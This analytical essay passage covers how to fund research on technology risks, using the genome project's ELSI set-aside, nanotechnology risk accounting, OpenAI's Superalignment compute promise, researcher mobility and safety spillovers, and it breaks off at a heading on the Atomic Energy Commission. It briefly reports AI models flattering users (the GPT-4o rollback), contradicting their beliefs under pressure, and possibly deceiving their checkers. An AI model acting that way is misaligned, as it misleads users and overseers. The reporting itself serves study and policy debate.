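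Myers suggests another approach, which is to pay for the move itself. He knows of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always expect papers, and scientists still learning a subject will struggle to produce good ones. Two years' salary, some new equipment (a single instrument often costs more than $100,000) and a place in an experienced group might achieve more than a large research grant. No funder seems to have tested this properly.

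Sudden growth in funding creates problems even when enough researchers want to move. Suppose a funder supports 400 four-year grants, of which 100 end each year, so it awards 100 new ones. If the budget doubles at once, the funder can award 500 grants in the first year but only 100 in each of the next three. Researchers who spent the first year preparing to enter the field will be too late for the extra grants. If the budget grows by 15% a year instead, the funder awards 160 grants in the first year and about 170 in the second, and the budget still doubles in five years.

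The NIH had a milder version of this trouble when its budget doubled. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the rapid increase and the standstill after it disrupted biomedical researchers' careers and did little to improve the prospects of young researchers. When grants became scarce, researchers submitted more proposals, which overloaded the reviewers. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend increasing spending smoothly towards a chosen share of GDP and temporarily funding laboratories that lose a grant.

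They would also choose the younger of two equally good applicants, because that person has more time to use what they learn on the grant. If learning a new subject takes two years, a researcher with twenty years left can use the knowledge for eighteen, while one with five years left has only three. AI safety is short of supervisors, which is a reason to make exceptions, even for people a few years from retirement.

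When the danger is immediate, funders have little time to grow a field gradually. In 2020 it made sense to pay almost anyone who might help against COVID-19, however far they had to move from their previous work. But the first vaccines appeared within a year largely because small groups had already spent years studying coronaviruses and messenger RNA, when few funders thought either subject urgent.

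## Reserving part of a research budget for risks

A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a larger research budget for work on risks, so nobody has to argue for that work again every year. It can keep small groups studying neglected dangers in years when few people are worried about them. The money grows with spending on the technology, but it also shrinks when that spending is cut, even if the danger is as great as before.

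Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on a new technology and wants 10% of that to go to research on its risks. It first has to decide who sets the share. A programme director can easily set one and later drop it, whereas a share set by law lasts until legislators change it. Then someone has to define which projects count. If any project with some relevance to safety counts, managers may meet part of the target by relabelling, which means describing existing work as risk work. If they already fund $6 million of such projects, the set-aside adds only $4 million of new work.

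The government also has to decide who chooses the projects. The director of the main programme knows the science well but has little reason to fund a study that might embarrass the programme. The results must also reach someone who can act on them. If a study shows that a new material scars the lungs, for example, it has to be read by someone who can change how factories handle the material.

### Ethics money in the Human Genome Project

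In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, held a press conference as the first head of the Human Genome Project at the NIH. The project was about to map all human DNA, and people feared that employers and insurers would use genetic tests against those who carried diseases. *Self-Critical Federal Science* reports that Watson, prompted by a reporter's question, reserved 3 to 5% of the budget for studying such problems, and that he chose the figure on his own authority.

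The programme took the name ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces its history. The NIH began by reserving 3% and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, the other American agency in the project, had not planned to reserve anything until Senator Al Gore criticised it at a hearing in 1989. It then spent a steady 3%. In 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on ethical and legal issues. Other countries reserved similar shares. In 2001, for example, the Dutch government, copying the idea, set aside 4% of the €189 million it was spending on genomics.

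The set-aside at the genome centre, now the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The institute applies the 5% to the money it gives outside researchers ($437 million in 2021), not to its own laboratories. Between 2018 and 2021, the share stayed just above the legal minimum, at 5.1% to 5.4%.

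The programme did produce specialists. Dolan and colleagues point out that before it started there was almost no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology, and that scholars have since written thousands of articles and books. In 2020, about 18% of the money went on training. In 2023, 60% paid for projects that researchers had proposed themselves. A young lawyer could expect the money to still be there in ten years, unlike the nuclear specialists who depended on the MacArthur Foundation. Dolan works at a centre that the institute funds, so the account is partly the field's view of itself, though it is fairly critical.

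Some bioethicists feared that funding from the genome project would draw colleagues away from other urgent problems in medicine and make them reluctant to criticise the project. They also expected the funding to shift attention from the project itself to the uses of genetic knowledge.

The institute credits the programme with some influence on American law. It says research on privacy and discrimination added momentum to a 2008 act that bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people. This modest claim is probably true, but patients' groups had campaigned for such a law for years. There is better evidence that the programme influenced the Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene. ELSI research informed a federal advisory committee's report, which became part of the evidence in the case.

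Most of these laws restrain insurers, employers and patent holders. Genome scientists got better consent forms and a data-sharing policy, which are useful, but nothing on Dolan and colleagues' list slowed the sequencing or stopped a line of research.

The programme came closest to real power through a working group that drafted policies on insurance and privacy. In 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, a law professor who chaired the group, resigned in protest and accused the genome centre of interfering with its budget and public positions. Collins denied that he had stopped anyone from expressing an opinion, but he said the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, thought it absurd to spend 95% on mapping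 genes and 5% on the social consequences, and suggested a 50:50 split.

Collins and a Department of Energy official then commissioned an outside review. It found the group's task too broad for any single body and recommended that a committee under the health secretary take over policy. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed. In an early description, NHGRI had given the programme the job of "developing initial policy options", but by 2003 the institute's advisers were writing that the programme had no mandate to oversee policy.

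Andrews saw this as an attack on the group's independence. She reported that Watson had once said of the programme, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." He may have been joking, and she was hardly neutral by then. But the policy work moved to committees closer to the government, one of which wrote the report that reached the Supreme Court. The programme seems to have influenced the law more through bodies that the genome institute did not run.

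### Nanotechnology and the problem of counting

Nanotechnology is the design of materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, far thinner than a human hair. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, and some animal studies have found that carbon nanotubes scar the lungs. The US government started the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to coordinate its nanotechnology research.

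Nobody formally reserved a share of this money for research on risks. The initiative had no budget of its own and no authority over the participating agencies. Each agency chose its own projects and reported how much it had spent on environmental, health and safety research, and officials added up the figures. A share of 5% therefore reflected the agencies' own choices and didn't commit them to any level of spending.

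The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected the reported figures in *Nanotechnology* (2012). The figures exclude one-off stimulus money.

| Year | Reported risk research (2010 dollars) | Share of nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $43.3 million | 3% |
| 2007 | $53.5 million | 3% |
| 2008 | $71.9 million | 4% |
| 2009 | $76.6 million | 4% |
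| 2010 | $90.2 million | 5% |

The auditors had already examined the 2006 figure, which was $37.7 million before adjustment for inflation. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reviewed 119 projects that agencies had reported as risk research and found that 22, worth about $7 million, were mainly about something else. Many explored how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals. That work is worthwhile and even protective, but it doesn't show whether the dust in a factory's air is harmful to workers.

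The officials may not have meant to mislead anyone. They told the auditors that they had put these projects under risk because no other category fitted better, and that they had no guidance on how to split a project that covered several topics. Agencies also left out some relevant research. For example, the NIH didn't count its studies of drug delivery with nanomaterials as risk research because safety wasn't their main purpose, even though they show how the materials behave inside the body.

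GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance. The office issued none, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. In its 2012 audit, GAO found that 43 of 236 projects, worth about $15 million, were not clearly about risks. That was 18% of the projects, the same share as in its earlier audit. The National Science Foundation, which funded 20 of the 43, had reported projects with only some relevance to safety.

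Without them, the share in 2006 falls from 2.9% to about 2.4%, and the share in 2010 from 4.7% to about 3.9%. So relabelling exaggerated the amount of risk research but doesn't explain its growth. About $8 million of the increase came from two regulators whose spending the initiative had not previously reported. Without those regulators too, spending still roughly doubled over four years, adjusted for inflation.

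In 2006 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, whose job is to study dangers to workers, devoted all its nanotechnology research to risks. The Environmental Protection Agency devoted 82%, the National Science Foundation 6% and the National Institute of Standards and Technology 3%. The first two did this without a quota, so Congress might have got more useful work by giving them more money than by asking every agency to spend 5% on risks.

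Nobody could tell whether 5% was enough, either. GAO criticized the government's strategy for this research because it had no targets or deadlines for measuring progress and no proper estimate of what the work would cost.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling superintelligence, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

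The promise didn't make clear how much compute the team would get in any given year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. It might provide 20,000 chips in each of the four years, for a total of 80,000 chip-years. It might instead provide 5,000 a year, for a total of 20,000 chip-years. It could also reach 20,000 by providing 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the last. Under this last schedule, a team that got 1% of the chips in its first year would have had no grounds for complaint. One person interviewed by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said that nobody ever told the team which of these the company meant.

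The amount was also based on the compute OpenAI had in 2023, not on what it would have later. If its stock of chips doubled every year, 20,000 chips would be a fifth of the total at the start and only 2.5% three years later. And OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem, not exclusively to the new team. It called the team its main bet on basic research but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their compute toward the promise.

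By Kahn's account, though, the team itself never got close to 20%. Six unnamed people familiar with its work told him that it got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget and that executives routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

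Most of these people spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The shortage is therefore well established, but the exact percentage is much less certain without the company's usage records.

The set-aside was weak because the team depended heavily on Sutskever's standing inside the company. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work after that, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to win it more compute. Five of the sources thought the shortages got worse from then on, though another person said they had existed from the beginning.

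The team published a paper in December 2023 about using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the lack of compute delayed its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company reassigned the roughly 25 other members. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of OpenAI's wider research.

One argument for spreading safety researchers around a company is that they can see new models early and work with the people who train them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between testing and development. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, is open to the new arrangement but accepts that critics have good reason to doubt that it will give safety enough priority. The arrangement also makes the promise even harder to check, because there is no longer a team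 whose compute anyone could measure.

### Three tests of a set-aside

A set-aside is more likely to work if outsiders can check what counts towards it, if someone other than the head of the main programme controls the money, and if findings reach a person who can act on them. None of the three cases does well on all three counts.

| | Genome project | Nanotechnology | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition that outsiders can check | Mostly: a legal minimum and a public record of grants | Partly: a written definition that agencies applied differently | No: unclear yearly amounts and no public accounts |
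| Independent control of the money | Partly: outside experts review proposals, but the institute sets priorities | No: each agency decided for itself | No: executives allocated compute |
| Route from finding to decision | Indirect, through advisory committees and courts | Partly: regulators took part but often lacked powers | No public rule linking findings to decisions |

Research on risks was easiest to define in the genome programme. Geneticists can't easily pass off DNA sequencing as law or ethics, because the two kinds of work involve different people and journals. Some relabelling is still possible. Genome research needs thousands of volunteers, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review might find many ethics projects designed to recruit them. The boundary is much less clear in AI, because developers and safety researchers use the same chips and similar methods, and Gan notes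 that even honest safety research can advance capabilities. The genome programme's fairly good record is therefore weak evidence that a set-aside for AI would be as easy to check.

In 1992 a House committee recommended that Congress create an independent advisory commission on the genome programme's implications and pay for it with some of the ELSI money. Such a commission could have published its anthology without asking Collins. But outsiders may misunderstand the science or arrive too late to influence it. At a private company, they also can't learn much unless the company gives them access.

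Research on nanotechnology's risks could perhaps reach regulators most directly, because research agencies and regulators sat in the same working group. But it didn't always lead to binding rules. In 2013 the occupational safety institute recommended limiting carbon nanotubes in workplace air to one microgram per cubic metre. The institute can only recommend limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which can impose them, advised employers to follow the recommendation but didn't make it binding. The consumer products regulator had no power to require approval before companies sold products containing nanomaterials.

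OpenAI's risk researchers could have had the shortest route from finding a danger to delaying a model, since the people who could delay it worked in the same company. But a team whose requests for chips are refused probably can't get a product delayed either.

### A third of AI research budgets

In *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and 24 co-authors asked major technology companies and public funders to spend a far larger share, at least a third of their AI research budgets, on safety and ethical use. A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists had asked leading developers for the same fraction in October 2023.

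Bengio and his co-authors reasoned that companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, while only about 1 to 3% of AI papers were on safety. They doubted that making models larger would solve problems such as models learning to deceive the people checking them. Researchers would need new methods for overseeing such models, understanding how they work and testing them for dangerous abilities, and might not have long to develop those methods.

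This is a good argument for spending much more, but not for spending a third in particular. The fraction seems to stand for the idea that safety should matter about as much as capabilities. A third is still closer to Duster's half than to the 5% Congress chose for the genome programme.

Funding on this scale could easily exceed what good projects can use. If half the employees of the four frontier labs in Olson's comparison did research, a third of those researchers would be about 1,830 people, roughly five times the safety staff reported in her column. The field can't supervise that many newcomers at once. After the anthrax letters, a similar surge in funding raised the cost per published paper.

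It may also be too early to answer some questions, however much funding they receive. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, favours heavy investment in research on AI risks but thinks a mature understanding could take decades. Researchers can't run experiments on an AI system that doesn't exist yet, or count the accidents it has caused. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to adopt rough safety rules now and revise them as they learn, alongside the research.

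A research budget pays for compute as well as researchers. Suppose a lab spends $9 billion a year on research and gives a third of it to safety. Paying 300 safety researchers $1.5 million each would take $450 million, and the remaining $2.55 billion would buy $8.5 million of compute for each of them. If OpenAI's team had to shelve its ambitious ideas for lack of chips, some of that money could be useful without any new staff. How much is hard to say, because the first million dollars of compute will normally help a researcher more than the eighth.

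Funders can also raise the share gradually. A lab that starts at 5% and adds four percentage points a year reaches about a third in seven years, which is long enough to train supervisors. Letting unspent money carry over to the next year would help, because nobody would have to fund a poor project at year's end to meet the target. Raising the share gradually is reasonable if there are seven years to spare. If there aren't, it is faster to move experienced developers and their chips into safety work now and accept that some of the money will be wasted.

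The harder problem is the definition, because "safety and ethical use" is a very broad phrase. Including ethics roughly doubles the count of safety papers at AI conferences. A company could get much of the way to a third by counting work on computer security, content filters and making a chatbot follow instructions. Some of this is real safety work, but customers would pay for much of it anyway. A useful law would need to specify how much companies must spend on dangers that customers don't pay them to prevent, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

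The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI focus on what developers must do about serious risks, such as assessing them and publishing safety plans, and neither sets a minimum share of spending. Requirements like these are better than a spending rule when regulators know what to ask for, because a company that meets a good standard cheaply has done nothing wrong. A spending rule makes more sense when nobody yet knows how to write the standard. Some recent proposals, including one from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, would set minimum shares of compute rather than money.

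Public funders would be the easiest place to start, because they already publish their grants and a legislature could set their share for risk research by law, as Congress did in 1993. Auditors could then read the project descriptions, as they did for nanotechnology, and subtract any projects that aren't about risks. To check a company's share, auditors would need to see what its chips were running.

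## What changes when one researcher moves

When an engineer leaves a frontier lab to work on AI safety, it seems obvious that the lab will make slower progress. But the lab may fill the post within weeks, and the engineer may discover something in the new job that developers can use. For each person who moves from development to risk work:

change in development = −(1 − r) + σ

Here r is the lost work that a replacement restores, and σ is the development that spills over from the person's new work. Both are fractions of the person's former development work.

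Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 0.8 and σ is 0.3. When one researcher moves, development loses 0.2 of a researcher-year and gets back 0.3, a net gain of 0.1. If r is only 0.3 and σ stays the same, development has a net loss of 0.4. The gain in risk work is counted separately. If 100 people move, risk work gains up to 100 researcher-years in both cases, while development gains 10 in the first case and loses 40 in the second.

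So a programme that recruits developers into safety can be worth its cost without slowing anything down. Someone who mainly wants to slow development needs to know r and σ, but nobody seems to have measured either for AI. The best evidence on r comes from other sciences that suddenly lost researchers for reasons unrelated to their research.

### Who fills the gap

A lab that replaces an engineer often hires from another company, which then has a vacancy of its own. The chain ends when somebody enters the field from outside or when an employer decides to do without. In a simple labour market, a departure pushes pay up slightly, which attracts some newcomers and makes some employers give up. If ε is again the elasticity of the number of researchers, and η is the percentage by which employers cut posts when pay goes up by 1%, then:

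r = ε/(ε + η)

When an engineer leaves a lab, the field as a whole replaces a share r of the lost work. This share depends on how strongly the supply of workers (ε) and employers' demand for them (η) respond to pay. With η at 1, r is 0.17 when ε is 0.2 and 0.8 when ε is 4. In the first case, the lab may replace all the engineer's work while the field replaces only a sixth of it. If employers are so rich that they barely react to pay, r is higher, reaching 0.5 when η and ε are both 0.2. It also rises over the years as more students qualify.

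This arithmetic treats every researcher as equally good. The history of German universities shows what happens when replacements are worse. In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including professors, and of some political opponents. Of the 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going.

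*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany to estimate that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much output normally varies. The loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings to wartime bombs lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) attributes the lasting decline after the dismissals to a fall in the quality of later hires.

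Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists. But those losses happened because a dictatorship drove out a large part of several fields at once, and it also kept Jewish candidates from applying for the vacancies. One engineer who leaves a company with thousands of applicants is far easier to replace. A walkout by a fifth of a lab's senior researchers would be a closer comparison.

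In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that they became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. This suggests that when an ordinary researcher leaves, a laboratory loses little more than that person's own work, though university scientists in the 1930s depended on one another less than engineers who share a training run do today.

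Losing an eminent scientist does hurt close collaborators. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close the coauthors' ideas were to the star's than on physical closeness or social ties, which may explain why Waldinger found no effect among people who merely worked in the same department. If a star has 40 coauthors and each loses 6% of their output, the combined loss equals the output of 2.4 coauthors, in addition to the star's own work. For the very best people, r could therefore start out below zero.

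It may not stay there, because outsiders move in. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. The study used the same text-similarity formula as Myers to find the papers closest to each scientist's recent work. It then compared the resulting 3,076 narrow subfields with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

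After a star scientist's death, former coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. After five years, the outsiders' gain offset the coauthors' loss. The additional papers mostly drew on work from outside the subfield, and the number of outsiders' papers among the 1% most cited rose by 38%. Azoulay and his co-authors think newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

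Altogether the subfields published 5.2% more, not counting the star's own papers. If the star would have written ten papers for every 100 by other people, the increase makes up for about half of them, so r is 0.52. But the estimate is so imprecise that r could be anything from about zero to slightly more than 1. It also doesn't account for what the newcomers would have done otherwise. If they came from another branch of the same dangerous technology, r for the technology as a whole is lower.

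Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do everything. Frontier AI looks similar, since an outsider with a better idea can't simply start training a large model. But when a star leaves, the lab keeps its chips and code, so a deputy can carry on, and a person who moves to safety research is still alive to answer questions.

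An eminent researcher can also draw other people into the new field. Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 found work in the United States. Moser and colleagues compared 60 technology classes in which these émigrés patented with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to do well anyway, so in the 2013 draft Moser and colleagues also predicted the émigrés' fields from the subjects dismissed chemists had worked on before 1933. This raised the estimate to 71%.

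Nearly all of the effect came from Americans who were new to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Established inventors did not become more productive. The 26 people probably weren't responsible for the whole effect, since younger refugee chemists worked on the same subjects, and the estimate shrinks when Moser and colleagues allow for trends that had begun before 1933. By contrast, they note that when Soviet mathematicians emigrated, American mathematicians in the same fields published less, possibly because they were all competing for the same journal pages and other resources.

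AI safety has plenty of applicants but too few people to supervise them, so a senior recruit would probably have an effect more like the chemists' than the mathematicians'. A junior recruit does not bring this added benefit.

### When safety research speeds up development

Training on human feedback is the best-known case of spillover in AI. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They trained one model to predict the answers, then trained the robot to score well with that model. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

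By 2022 OpenAI had applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT came out later that year. Training on human feedback made chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to make a bomb, and it also made them much more appealing to paying customers.

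How much of this belongs in σ depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers. Christiano argued in 2023 that their work had a fairly small effect on the pace of AI, because developers could have got much of the benefit by training models to copy good human answers. He was defending his own work, but he is probably right that somebody would have found a way to make language models follow instructions, since there was so much money in it. Still, only a few people did the early research, so if they brought the chatbot boom forward by even six months, σ for that project was very large.

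A few projects like this could account for most of the spillover from safety research. Suppose 100 projects each take one researcher-year. If 99 don't help developers and one saves them 30 researcher-years, σ averages 0.3, although anyone judging by a typical project would estimate it at zero.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for overlap more systematically in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models with high capability scores also ranked high on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were the same, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other.

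| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, as graded by another model | 78.7% |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots | 62.1% |
| Behaving ethically in adventure games | −49.9% |
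| Not telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several of the safety tests were hardly distinguishable from them. A lab could raise its scores on those safety tests by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They think the overlap is natural when the aim is to please people, because people prefer clever assistants.

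None of these percentages is an estimate of σ. A stronger model usually knows more about ethics, but teaching a model about ethics needn't make it better at mathematics. A funder can use the table as a guide to where extra people are needed. Knowledge of ethics improves as models grow, even if nobody works on it, while flattery was worse in the more capable models.

The models in that comparison are old now, but later work supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Ren and another group of co-authors released MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a training method descended from the 2017 safety method had made a product less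 safe.

A low correlation between models' safety scores and their general capabilities does not rule out spillover either. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. Later that year, another group used the same pattern-copying task to design a faster alternative to the standard kind of model. The alternative did not replace the standard kind. Testing how models score on safety would not have revealed the connection between the two projects.

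σ can also be negative. A researcher who shows that a model helps people make pathogens may delay its release by months, and the developers will spend part of that time on fixes. Economists who model how labs divide their computing power have to guess at σ too. For people, a reasonable guess is that it is well above zero for work that makes current products more obedient, and small for most work on deception, dangerous capabilities or screening for misuse.

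### Whether cautious people should work at frontier labs

People worried about AI have argued for years about whether to work at the companies that build it. Those in favour point out that the labs will build their models anyway. An employee can see a model months before the public does, learn how the company trained it and try a safety method on it, while an outsider has to work with whatever the company releases. A safety method is also useless until somebody builds it into a product. And if a test gives an alarming result a week before launch, it matters a good deal whether anyone in the launch meeting takes it seriously.

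On this view, the job is easier to justify when r is high, meaning that the lab would otherwise have hired someone almost as good. A cautious employee then adds little to development and takes a place from a person who may care less about the danger. Resigning also does little to stop the work, and the Manhattan Project continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Experience from the job is also useful elsewhere, as it was for Beth Barnes at METR.

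The opponents' best argument is that a lab gets a great deal from cautious employees and has to give them very little. It gets their work and a reputation for responsibility, which helps it recruit and reassures regulators. But their influence lasts only as long as executives allow. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, couldn't get the compute it was promised, even with the chief scientist in charge.

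Working at a company may also change a researcher's judgment. Researchers will find it easy to conclude that the next model is safe enough if their savings are in the company's shares, their friends all work there and they sincerely believe the competitors are worse. Colleagues who can't accept that conclusion leave, and those who remain agree with one another more. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressed departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth, which few people would have done. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

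Both sides can cite the events of November 2023 as evidence. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within days. This shows that employees can force a frontier lab to change course, but they used that power to restore the chief executive, shortly before a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich. The board had explained itself badly, and many of the employees who made the threat may have been right to be angry. Still, it seems unlikely that as many would threaten to resign over a safety test.

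Anthropic is an even harder case. Former OpenAI employees, several of them worried about safety, founded it in 2021. It has since published a large amount of safety research and become one of the strongest developers. In the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, adding a competitor leads every firm to put more of its resources into speed. Anthropic's defenders reply that the race would have happened anyway and that it is better to have a careful company near the front, but there is no way to observe what would have happened without Anthropic.

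The effect of one researcher's move into development depends largely on the job. An ordinary developer is fairly easy to replace, so joining a company does little harm but also brings little influence over its decisions. A leading researcher might change those decisions, but would also speed up development most. In both cases, taking a development job in the hope of gaining influence later is a poor bet, because the development work comes first and the influence may never come.

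A safety post adds to development mainly through σ, so it is much easier to defend, provided the employee can study the strongest models and publish what goes wrong. Applicants can check some of this beforehand by asking the lab to name a model it delayed or changed because a safety researcher objected, and then asking former employees whether the story is true.

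## Developing and regulating in one institution or two

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The committee relied on five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity producer. Another consultant was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, recommended that one international body, the Atomic Development Authority, both develop and control the technology.

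*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Authority own or lease the world's supplies of uranium and thorium and run every plant whose product could go into bombs. Nations and companies could still do the less dangerous work. The report's consultants did not trust inspection alone. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each mine's owner intended. Giving the Authority a monopoly would make any other uranium mine a warning sign, whatever its owner said.

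The consultants also expected that an agency that only policed, and did no development of its own, would soon know too little to recognise new ways of making material for bombs. The plants at Oak Ridge that separated uranium for the bomb were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but someone might one day find a way to do it on a smaller scale. The agency couldn't simply hire experts who would recognise such a change, because "a mere policing, inspecting or suppressing function would neither attract nor hold them", in the words of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Acheson's committee agreed, and in its covering letter to the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) it preferred an agency with "affirmative powers" to one with "merely police-like powers".

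The claim about recruitment was an informed guess, since several of these men had just hired scientists for the wartime project. Nobody tested it, because the Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations. The claim now seems too strong, because later inspectorates have been able to recruit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has hired hundreds of staff, although it does almost nothing except police a ban. The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency has also hired hundreds, though the agency as a whole also promotes nuclear power.

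The worry that regulators will know too little seems better founded. Before 1991, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed its secret attempt to build a bomb. However, they had little right to look anywhere else, so better physicists might have missed it too.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States combined development and regulation in one domestic agency. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, with Lilienthal as its first chairman, and in 1954 told it both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. In 1961 the AEC's regulators stopped reporting to the general manager, who ran the development programmes, but the same five commissioners still made the final decisions on both.

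Then utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600%, so each regulator had four to five times as much work.

The regulators didn't control the safety research either. The division that developed reactors ran it, under Milton Shaw, an engineer whose priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. Regulators could ask his division for experiments on ordinary water-cooled reactors but had no budget to pay for them, and Shaw moved money from that research to the breeder. In the early 1960s, the AEC had planned a large test of what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. The first such test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, when about 70 power reactors were already running in the United States.

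That test mattered because of the emergency core cooling system. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor's cooling water escapes as steam, and the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction has stopped. Emergency pumps have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tried this on a small electrically heated model, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

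AEC officials replied that the model was too unlike a real reactor to prove anything. They were partly right, but they had no large experiment to replace it. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules based mainly on computer calculations. Critics led by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, challenged the rules at hearings that began in January 1972 and took up about 125 days.

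The most damaging witnesses were researchers from the AEC's own laboratories at Oak Ridge and in Idaho, who testified that they doubted the calculations. Documents showed that some of the regulators doubted them too. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, lowering the highest permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. When the large test finally ran, the core stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted.

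This story supports both sides of the argument about institutions. The people who found the weakness knew about it because they worked with reactors for a developer, as Lilienthal's consultants would have expected. But the developer also decided what to spend on their experiments, and the public heard their doubts only because outsiders forced a hearing. The system probably worked all along, but nobody could have known that in 1971. A regulator with its own research money might have settled the question years earlier.

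### The split of 1974

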